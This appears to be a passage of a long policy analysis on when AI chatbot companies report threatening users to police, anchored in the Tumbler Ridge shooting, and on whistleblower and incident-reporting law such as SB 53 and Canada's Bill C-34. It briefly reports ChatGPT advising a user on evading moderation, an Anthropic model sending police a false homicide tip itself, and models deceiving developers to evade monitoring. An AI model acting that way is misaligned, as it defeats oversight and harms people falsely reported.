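The EU also comes closest to requiring companies to report threats. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police, even if the crime has not happened yet. A hosting service is one that stores information at its users' request. ChatGPT stores conversations, but lawmakers were thinking mainly of social networks and file storage, and it isn't clear that the article covers private chats with a bot. A company with European users should plan as if it does, because the article requires only a suspicion, a much lower threshold than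 any chatbot company is known to use.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police and decided not to, as the Wall Street Journal first reported and TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) recounts. OpenAI banned the account. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

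Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but it missed this one.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to a local school and killed six more people, five of them students, before killing herself, according to an Al Jazeera article that the Dominican Republic Post republished as *The chatbot murder guide* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that she also injured about 25 people. After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). It discovered the second account only after the authorities released her name.

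There were also warning signs outside OpenAI. Local police had been to the family's home after Van Rootselaar started a fire while on drugs. She had posted about guns on Reddit and apparently built a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall. This doesn't prove that a call from OpenAI would have stopped her. But a report that looks weak to a company can look much stronger to police who have already been to the user's home, which is a good reason to refer some cases that the company finds ambiguous.

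In late February Solomon and three other ministers met OpenAI executives in Ottawa. Solomon was disappointed that they brought no "substantial new safety protocols", and Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI didn't change, as Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, recounts. Two days after the meeting, O'Leary sent the letter, which promised to:

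- keep revising the referral criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts
- set up direct contacts with the Canadian police
- point users in distress to help in their own area
- get better at catching banned users who return, starting with the most dangerous
- periodically reassess the thresholds at which software flags possible violence

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria and would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She wrote that the work with outside experts dated from "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI had probably begun it before the shooting. But the company evidently didn't apply the new criteria to Van Rootselaar's old case in time. A company that loosens its criteria should review the cases it recently decided not to refer. There are few of them, since only the most worrying cases reach a referral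 decision, and staff have already read the conversations.

In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter in a local newspaper apologizing for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* notes that OpenAI's account of its safety process, released a few days later, does not mention Tumbler Ridge.

### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that 38 Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI were in one federal court in California by late September 2026. Victims' families brought all but one. The Province of British Columbia and the local school board filed the other on September 21 to recover public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. They allege that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, but the company's leaders declined. No court has tested this allegation,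 and O'Leary's letter describes a human review but no disagreement between reviewers and leaders.

The province relies first on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. On December 7 OpenAI asked for the cases to end without a trial, arguing that it does not have the same "special duty to warn". The argument has some force, because a therapist has professional training, a relationship with the patient and a chance to ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers had only text. But they had flagged, read and discussed that text, so OpenAI can't easily claim that it knew nothing.

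The province also alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly, a claim that doesn't depend on comparing a chatbot with a therapist. To win on this claim, the province may have to show that the authorities or the public relied on the promise, which will be difficult. If it wins, companies will have a reason to promise less. Legislators could avoid that by requiring every company to publish a referral policy, because companies could then no longer protect themselves by staying silent.

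OpenAI has also defended ChatGPT's behavior, telling the court that the chatbot refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It said updates in fall 2025 annoyed her so much that her use of ChatGPT fell by over 90%. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's account does not necessarily contradict what the plaintiffs say the chatbot did. Bot Mutiny reports that Mother Jones found ChatGPT had also advised her on avoiding OpenAI's moderation systems.

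The figures may help OpenAI show that its model usually behaved well, but they reflect badly on its escalation process. A user whom the chatbot has refused 1,800 times is plainly unusual, and a simple count of refusals would have identified her. OpenAI had banned her first account in June, so the complaints about the fall updates presumably came from her second account, which OpenAI says it had not noticed. Companies should flag an account for repeated refusals alone.

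### OpenAI's old and new criteria

OpenAI's earlier public standard, from August 2025, allowed human reviewers to report a user who posed an imminent threat to others (Gizmodo). The company explained its decision about Van Rootselaar by saying her activity did not show an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist).

The new criteria keep the words "imminent and credible" but change the evidence a reviewer needs. The old approach seems to have looked for a plan with a target, a means and a time. Under the new criteria, a case can qualify even if the user never mentions those details. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

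The change makes sense because many dangerous people don't announce a plan. In a 2025 case in Connecticut, a man who called ChatGPT his best friend came to believe that his elderly mother was spying on him and trying to poison him. He killed her and then himself. A reviewer looking for a target, a weapon and a date might have found none in a conversation about these fears, but a psychiatrist would probably have worried about the mother.

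But the new criteria are harder to apply consistently. "Potential risk of imminent violence", O'Leary's phrase, could cover many angry people. One reviewer might refer a user whom another would dismiss, and neither would clearly be wrong. OpenAI could reduce the inconsistency by publishing a few invented cases with the decision it would reach in each. It could also give several reviewers the same past cases and measure how often they agree.

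OpenAI has also made its promise firmer. In August 2025 it said reviewers "could" report a threat, but in its April 2026 post it wrote that when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk, "we notify law enforcement". A regulator could hold the company to that public commitment.

### How many users OpenAI reports

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown when it announced the figure on October 30. If referrals continued at this pace for a year, OpenAI would refer about one user in every million. It reports child abuse material about 300 times as often as it makes these referrals.

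It is hard to judge whether 200 referrals is too many or too few. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the looser criteria increased the number. The figure also doesn't show how many of these users were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027. The most useful additions to these reports would be the number of cases that reviewers considered but decided not to refer, the time from flag to referral, and what the police found.

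The police can also ask a company for data in an emergency. OpenAI received 10 such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026. These requests can't replace referrals, because the police must already know about the person and suspect that they use ChatGPT.

### What happened after three referrals

A referral by OpenAI may have prevented a murder in Florida. A 25-year-old financial analyst began telling ChatGPT about a breakup in March 2026 and later described a plan to kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He said he would wait for her in her gym's parking lot and shoot her if she refused to take him back. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which cites USA Today.

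Deputies checked on the woman, who had saved screenshots of the harassing messages he sent her. They arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, so we cannot know whether he would have attacked her. But he was stalking her, she was already afraid of him, and the police had her screenshots as well as his chats. The referral would have been justified even if he never meant to carry out the plan.

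The second case is more doubtful. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police for allegedly threatening its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user had claimed to own a semi-automatic rifle and suggested that he had Amodei "in his sights". The user told the San Francisco Standard that he was joking, and the police did not detain or charge him.

Anthropic could reasonably take such a message seriously, and the lack of a charge doesn't make the report a mistake. But a company is badly placed to judge a threat against its own chief executive. Its staff may overreact, or outsiders may suspect that they did. An outside threat-assessment specialist should decide such cases when there is time.

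The San Francisco report was one of two that Anthropic made within six weeks, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa criticizes the company for having no published threshold for making such reports. Without one, users can't know what would lead Anthropic to report them, and nobody outside the company can check whether it treats a threat to its chief executive like a threat to anyone else.

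A false report does more damage when no person has checked it. In October, Al Jazeera reported that an Anthropic model had itself submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. A trained person should make any referral to the police, whatever threshold a company chooses.

### Where to set the threshold

After Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The case for a lower reporting threshold is that failing to report a dangerous user can do much more harm than reporting a harmless one. OpenAI's decision not to report Van Rootselaar may have contributed to eight deaths, whereas reporting her, if she had turned out to be harmless, would have meant an unpleasant police visit for a teenager.

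That comparison is too simple, because a lower threshold affects everyone who resembles her. Suppose 200 referrals lead the police to 20 people who would otherwise have attacked someone, and a lower threshold produces 2,000 referrals that lead them to 30. One referral in 67 would then lead to a would-be attacker, but the 1,800 extra referrals would lead to only 10 more, or one in 180. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on what happens to the 179 other people referred for each additional would-be attacker found.

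A police report could harm some users, because a police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot "reliably" tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm, and gave the example of a novelist working out a murder plot. Users who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in a chatbot, and the company would then get no warning.

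Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, thinks forcing companies to build surveillance systems is "probably a bridge too far", though she accepts that AI may make mass killings easier. Her objection applies most strongly to companies that don't already screen conversations. OpenAI does, and companies like it still have to decide what to do about a threat their staff have already read.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues for publishing policies rather than reporting more users. He would require companies to disclose the standards they use to decide when to do more than ban a user, along with yearly totals of their disclosures to the police. If a standard looked too strict, the government could develop a uniform one. He warns that a low threshold for reporting would spread to email, text messages and cloud storage, because the same logic applies to them. In his view, the law should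 judge a company on its process and whether the company followed it.

Geist is right that the ministers shouldn't have needed a meeting to learn OpenAI's rules. But disclosure alone would not have changed the decision in June 2025, because OpenAI followed its criteria, as far as outsiders can tell, and the criteria were too narrow. Publishing the criteria might have led someone to object earlier. It might also have helped a careful attacker stay below the threshold, though a company can publish its general standard and keep its detection methods secret.

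*Between 988 and 911*, published by the Social Science Research Council, summarizes a report by New York University's Center on Tech Policy. The center would require chatbot companies to maintain, disclose and follow a violence escalation policy. Companies would report credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the police after human review. They would decide how to handle conversations that are worrying but not clearly illegal, and might direct some users to the 988 crisis line. The framework includes privacy protections and imposes no general duty to monitor. It would hold companies accountable for carrying out their policies in good faith.

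The duty to follow the policy is the most valuable part of the framework, because it would let a regulator act against a company that ignored its own reviewers without punishing one that made an honest mistake. The weak point is the word "specific", which is closer to OpenAI's old criteria than to its new ones. Judging by OpenAI's description of the June 2025 account, the framework would have left the decision about Van Rootselaar to the company's discretion. The framework would work better if the policy also had to state how the company uses that discretion, including who decides and when a behavioral expert must see the case.

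### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. The bill would require each regulated company to publish a digital safety plan that includes its criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the police of content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). The plan would also have to give statistics on any notifications the company has made. The bill would not require chatbot companies to report threats to the police.

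This is close to Geist's proposal, but the words "if any" leave a large gap, because a company could comply by stating that it has no criteria. Parliament should delete those words so that every regulated company must decide on its criteria before a dangerous case arises.

According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP. These guidelines could matter more than the disclosure rule, since companies would struggle to defend reporting criteria much narrower than the regulator's. The bill would not require companies to monitor all content proactively.

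If a user expresses an intention to cause someone's death or serious injury, the chatbot service would also have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this requirement "almost certainly a direct response" to Tumbler Ridge.

The rule probably would not have helped there. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had already recommended professional help to Van Rootselaar over 500 times. An interruption may also make a user stop writing just before revealing a date or a name. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which the user fixates on violence. Whenever that happens, the software should send the conversation to a reviewer. Otherwise, the company will have cut off its best source of information without learning from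 it.

Companies that break the law could face penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The most serious offenses carry fines of up to 20 million dollars or 5%.

As of December 5, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. The police provisions have had less attention than a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech, which have been the center of debate. Much of the detail will depend on later regulations, and DLA Piper expects that the law may take years to apply in full.

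### One case under three sets of criteria

Suppose a user of Larkspur's chatbot spends three weeks writing about shooting people at his former college. He asks how quickly police arrived at past campus attacks and mentions that his uncle keeps rifles. He writes that "nobody there will be laughing for long", but names no victim or date. When the chatbot asks what he is planning, he replies that he is writing a screenplay, but the reviewer finds none in his account.

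The table shows how the case would probably come out, along with two variations.

| | OpenAI's old criteria | OpenAI's new criteria | NYU proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case as described | Ban, no referral | Expert review, then probably a referral | Company decides under its written policy |
| He adds that he will do it on Thursday morning | Referral | Referral | Referral after human review |
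| The reviewer finds 40 pages of screenplay with the same lines | No referral | Probably no referral, after a closer look | Probably no referral |

The old criteria, the new criteria and the NYU proposal all lead to the same decision when the user sets a date, and probably when the screenplay turns up. They differ on the original case, where there is a place and a possible weapon but no date. Under the old criteria, Larkspur would probably not report the user, because the date is missing. Under the new ones, an expert would weigh the missing date against the grievance, the access to rifles and the questions about police response times. The NYU proposal would let Larkspur choose, so the result would depend on how well Larkspur had written its policy.

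Larkspur should refer this case to the police. There is no sign of a screenplay, which would otherwise be a good explanation, and the rifles make waiting dangerous. It should make the referral before it bans the account or at the same time, because a ban alone may anger the user and would not warn anyone.

The content of Larkspur's report to the police matters almost as much as the decision to call them. The report should state that the user has named no victim or date, that he claims to be writing fiction, and that the rifles reportedly belong to his uncle, though nobody has confirmed they exist. It should also include the chatbot's side of the conversation, which was missing from the records that the Florida sheriff's office received, because a sentence about rifles reads differently if the chatbot brought up weapons first. With these details, an officer can begin by calling the uncle or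 the college. If Larkspur reports only "user planning campus shooting", the police are more likely to send an armed team to his door.

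## Getting warnings from staff to decision-makers

Employees often notice problems that no software has flagged. Suppose an engineer at Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, rechecks the filter test that cleared the model for launch. The filters stopped 961 of 1,000 new attack requests, just above the 95% the framework requires. She finds that 300 of the "new" requests were lightly edited copies of old ones, and the filters stopped all of them. They stopped only 661 of the other 700, or 94.4%, so Larkspur should not have released the model.

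The head of cyber risk signed that release and may not welcome the warning. Whether it goes further depends on who else is responsible for the risk and whether the engineer feels safe telling them.

### Who owns the risk

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice divide responsibility for a risk into the four roles described earlier. The Code's text, available on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, also suggests who should fill them. If a company follows the suggestions, the Code presumes that it has allocated responsibility properly. Larkspur might do it like this:

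| Role | Who the Code suggests | At Larkspur | Response to the faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them | Head of research, with the head of cyber risk under her | Repeat the test and decide whether to withdraw the model |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products | Chief risk officer | Check whether other tests reused old requests |
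| Oversight | A board committee | The board's risk committee | Ask why the release went ahead |
| Assurance | Internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Head of internal audit | Tell the committee whether the repair worked |

The Code gives ownership of a risk to the executives whose work creates it, because they can change that work. But they also want the product to launch, so the executive who monitors them must have no responsibility for research or product development. The engineer's warning should therefore go to the chief risk officer as well as to the head of cyber risk, who signed the release and would otherwise be the only one judging whether it was a mistake.

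Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a chief risk officer can't independently check the head of research's work if repeating a test means borrowing that person's computers. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement, such as one board member in place of a committee.

The Code lists signs that the arrangement is working, such as staff using the internal channels and saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. It makes sense to consider both together, because a lack of reports can mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody trusts the channel.

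### California's internal channel

California's SB 53 added a chapter to the state's Labor Code that requires large frontier developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous warnings.

The process is for any "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Larkspur's engineer probably qualifies, because her filters are meant to stop cyberattacks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains why other cases are less clear. In the Labor Code, critical safety incidents include a theft of model weights that causes loss of property, so anyone who works on information security might qualify. But a court could limit the group to the safety team, or even to the team members who deal with catastrophic risk.

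A covered employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She can also use it to report that the company has broken SB 53's other rules, for example by departing from its own framework. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response. It needs a two-way messaging system to do that without knowing her name.

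At least once a quarter, the company must share the warnings and its responses with its officers and directors. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. But if the engineer reports the faulty test the day after a briefing, the directors may not hear about it for three months, while customers continue to use the model. Larkspur should send urgent warnings to its officers and directors immediately and use the quarterly briefing to share any it missed.

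When a warning alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the law exempts the company from its duty to share the warning with that person. Read literally, the exception doesn't forbid the company to share it anyway, and the statute doesn't specify who should investigate. A company's own policy should keep the accused away from the file and name a substitute for each person who normally handles reports, including the head of compliance.

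### Protection against retaliation

The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, and it may not punish her for doing so. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Employers must tell covered employees about these rights through permanent workplace notices or in writing every year.

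If Larkspur fires the engineer and she sues, she must show that her warning more likely than not contributed to the decision. Larkspur must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. In the meantime, a judge can block the firing, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. If she wins, the judge can order Larkspur to pay her legal fees.

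Unlike some US whistleblower laws, SB 53 protects people who report only inside the company. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, points out in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, don't cover people who never report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Staff still have reasons to be wary of reporting internally. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. The figure somewhat exaggerates the danger, because most people report internally first, including 75% of those whose cases succeeded at the SEC in 2021. But part of the danger is real, because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

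Anonymity protects employees less than it seems to. If only five people at Larkspur work on the filters, an anonymous message about the filter test has five likely senders. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the sender. It also points out that the law opens the channel to anyone acting in good faith but protects only those with reasonable cause. An employee who is sincere but careless could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes her.

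The penalties are also small. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. An employee's lawsuit could cost the company more, though lawyers and researchers differ on how much. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises that employees may pursue damages for any harm they suffer. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Luskin objects that the statute doesn't spell out back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and expects long court fights over them.

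### Whether the law protects too few people

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as employees. The San Francisco Public Press compared the versions and reported that amendments in early September 2025 narrowed the group. The legislature's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the late changes.

AI companies often hire contractors for safety work, such as trying to make a model misbehave. Larkspur's framework rules out training its model on the test networks that an outside firm built. If Larkspur did so anyway, that firm's staff might be the first to notice, but SB 53 would not protect them if they reported it. The Public Press found that US laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railroads protect contractors and cover any safety hazard.

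Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to the Public Press. Gandhi said that if too many people had these protections, more of them would use the law unfairly, and that companies had legitimate fears about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. The fear about trade secrets seems weak. SB 53 protects disclosures to officials and within the company, but not to newspapers, and it exempts employees' reports from California's public-records law. A contractor could therefore report a faulty test to the attorney general without revealing anything to competitors.

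California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government or to a superior, and that now includes any breach of SB 53. The Public Press is therefore wrong to suggest that employees are protected only if they predict a catastrophe or someone has already been hurt. SB 53 uses its list of critical safety incidents to define who counts as a covered employee, not to limit what that employee can report.

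Employees therefore have a stake in how precisely the company writes its framework. Larkspur's first draft promised only "robust safeguards", and reusing 300 old requests would not clearly have broken that promise. Under that draft, the engineer would have had to argue that the mistake created a catastrophic risk. Under the second, she can point to the sentence that requires unseen requests.

But the general law doesn't help an employee whose company is doing something dangerous and legal. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's staff debated whether to call the police about a user. A content reviewer in California who thinks the company should make such a call usually can't point to a law that requires it. A single shooting would also rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. New York's general whistleblower law would help the reviewer more, because it covers "a substantial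 and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the Institute for Law & AI reads it as extending to significant harm to one person.

Some critics thought SB 53 protected employees too much. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, called it a "layoff shield", because an employee about to lose her job could file a complaint and get a judge to freeze the decision on little evidence. This risk is real but limited, because the judge needs reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, and the order can't stop the company from disciplining or firing her for unrelated conduct.

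On balance, the protected group is too narrow. Adding contractors and outside testers would add little burden for companies, since these people would report to the same few recipients as employees do. Senator Charles Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover independent contractors and former employees and would set no minimum number of deaths for a report to be protected, but it had not passed when AIWI reviewed the law in January 2026. Without waiting for the bill, a company can open its channel to everyone who works on its models and promise all of them the same protection.

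### What EU law protects since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered reports of AI Act violations. According to a guide on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the directive protects anyone in a professional relationship with a company subject to the act, as long as EU law governs the relationship. Former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers can all qualify. An employee could report, for example, that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, and would not have to estimate how many deaths could result.

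The European Commission's AI Office takes such reports through an online inbox. Whistleblowers can anonymously write in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The legal journal eucrim reports that the office aims to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Before August, the tool's users relied mainly on confidentiality for protection, because the directive did not automatically cover them.

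The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, though only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even then.

An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, which accepts reports from anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models. But if California law governs her job, the directive doesn't protect her, and SB 53 doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected reports. She would have to rely on her anonymity or her employer's policy. The Code of Practice mentions not retaliating against people who inform the authorities, but only as an example of a sign of a healthy risk culture.

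### What three companies have published

Many employees will read their company's policy before they read any statute. OpenAI has published the most complete policy, Anthropic has published one that covers a single subject, and Google DeepMind relies on its parent company's code of conduct.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published document | 13-page policy on misconduct and AI safety concerns | Policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's general Code of Conduct |
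| Who receives a safety warning | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer | Various Google channels |
| Main omission | Deadlines for AI safety concerns | Procedures for other violations | The internal policies with the details |

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, 2026, covers employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line", which lets the compliance team reply without learning who made the report. The team reviews safety concerns with experts and can refer a concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

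Under the policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the employee when the review is over. AIWI praises the deadlines without mentioning that they appear only in the misconduct procedure.

The difference could matter in a case like Larkspur's. Under OpenAI's definitions, an intentional violation of its AI safety policies is misconduct, while noncompliance with its safety framework is an example of a safety concern. If a colleague had reused the old requests on purpose, the engineer could expect an answer within 30 days, but if he had done it by accident, there would be no deadline for a reply. She probably wouldn't know which it was when she reported it. OpenAI could solve this by applying the same deadlines to both.

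The policy also says the safety review is not "a formal investigation", but that description can't remove SB 53's duty to send monthly updates on the warnings the law covers. AIWI notes that the policy doesn't mention those updates or the quarterly reports to directors, and that it provides no appeal and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do some of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to speak up can rely only on the policy. OpenAI seems to go further than the law in one way, by not limiting the anonymous line to covered employees.

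Under a policy Anthropic published in December 2025, staff can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously through an outside company's software. The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Since that officer helped decide on releases under version 2.2 of the scaling policy, an employee who thinks a release broke the rules may have to tell someone who approved it. Reports about the officer's own behavior go to Anthropic's president instead, but to use that route the employee has to accuse the officer personally. It would be better to send every report about a release decision to someone who had no part in that decision.

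The policy doesn't cover other violations of law, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not published at the time. Staff could be unsure which procedure applies to a breach of the company's separate framework for SB 53. Anthropic commits to monitoring how well its channel works, with internal and external reviews, which AIWI calls a first among frontier AI companies. The results would be more useful to employees if Anthropic published them.

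Google promises no retaliation in its Code of Conduct, which applies to contract staff as well as employees. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google DeepMind described much more detailed internal rules. It said it acknowledges a concern within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that employees may go to regulators if it misses these deadlines. These terms are better than OpenAI's, at least on paper. But Google DeepMind had not published the policies as of January 2026, so outsiders can't check its answers against them. A 90-day deadline doesn't look like a trade secret, so the company could publish at least that part.

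### When an early sign doesn't reach the right people

Warnings can fail to reach decision-makers even when staff are not afraid to speak up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team at the company noticed early signs of a security problem in late May 2026, but the significance of those signs was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related incident on July 5.

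An anonymous hotline would probably not have helped, because people use hotlines when they think something is wrong and nobody will listen. A company needs a more routine way to connect one team's odd observation with another team's emergency.

The cheapest way to pass on warnings is a shared incident log, in which every team records unexplained model behavior, the date and the system involved. Someone who handles an incident in July can then search for the system's name and find an entry from May. But the log would also list the company's weaknesses, which would make it useful to attackers and plaintiffs' lawyers. Out of Control raises a similar concern about SB 53's quarterly briefings, which it expects to give lawyers a record of what the board knew. It argues that legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers out of court, should cover anonymous reports and summaries of them.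 AIWI worries instead that a company could use privilege to hide the evidence an employee needs to prove retaliation. A reasonable compromise is to keep the factual log outside the legal department and let privilege cover only the lawyers' advice about it.

A log is useless if people don't write in it, so the company also needs to require staff to forward what they observe. OpenAI's policy already expects managers to escalate concerns promptly, but a manager who doesn't see why an observation matters won't regard it as a concern. The rule should therefore depend on facts anyone can check, such as "a model got past a control and we don't know how", rather than on how serious the matter seems. This will produce a lot of false alarms. If 300 researchers each forward one observation a month and an engineer spends 20 minutes on each, the work takes 100 hours a month, or well over half of one person's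 time. Larkspur can spare that time, but it shouldn't punish people for forwarding trivia, or they will soon stop forwarding observations.

Warnings should go to a named person, who knows that the job is theirs, because each member of a group inbox can assume that another has dealt with them. The recipient should also see reports from every team, since a pattern may be visible only to someone who has read both the May entry and the July one. But that one person may be on vacation, overloaded or responsible for the problem, so Larkspur also needs a trained deputy and a second route that bypasses them both.

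Finally, a time limit stops a warning from sitting unread, provided that something happens when the time runs out. OpenAI's new rule for its most severe automated alerts does this well. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. However, if false alarms at Larkspur paused a training run for six hours four times a month, the run would lose a full day each month, or about 3% of its time. That seems acceptable for severe alerts, but pausing for every odd result a researcher forwards would be excessive. For those results, Larkspur could give the recipient two working days to reply and automatically send the report to the chief risk officer if no reply comes.

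OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Before approving a restart, the responsible manager should also have to search the log for earlier reports about the same system and call the people who wrote them. This check might take an hour, and it would work even if nobody had understood the reports when they came in.

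## Reporting incidents to the authorities on time

Once a warning reaches someone with authority to act, that person may have to report it to the government, sometimes within a day. California, New York and Illinois require reports only of a "critical safety incident", which they define almost identically. The definition is so narrow that California officials did not apply it to the best-known AI security incident of 2026. The EU's Code of Practice covers more kinds of event and sets deadlines by the type of harm.

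### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature listed four kinds of event in SB 53:

1. Weight theft or tampering. Someone gets into a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or copies them out, and a death or bodily injury results.
2. Catastrophic harm. A catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, actually happens.
3. Loss of control. The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes a death or bodily injury.
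4. Deception. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a thief copied a model's weights and sold them to a hostile government, the developer would have nothing to report under SB 53 until someone was hurt. For weight theft and loss of control, the injury need not be serious, so a broken wrist is enough. The law does not define "loss of control".

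A report to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers file the report through an online portal, which also takes confidential reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

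The four items would fit on one page, but a company's lawyers may worry about giving the reasons. Even if the company isn't sure that an event qualifies, it has to explain in writing why the event does. For deception, that means stating that its model has become more dangerous. SB 53 reduces this concern by exempting the reports from California's public-records law.

### What starts each clock

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
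|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
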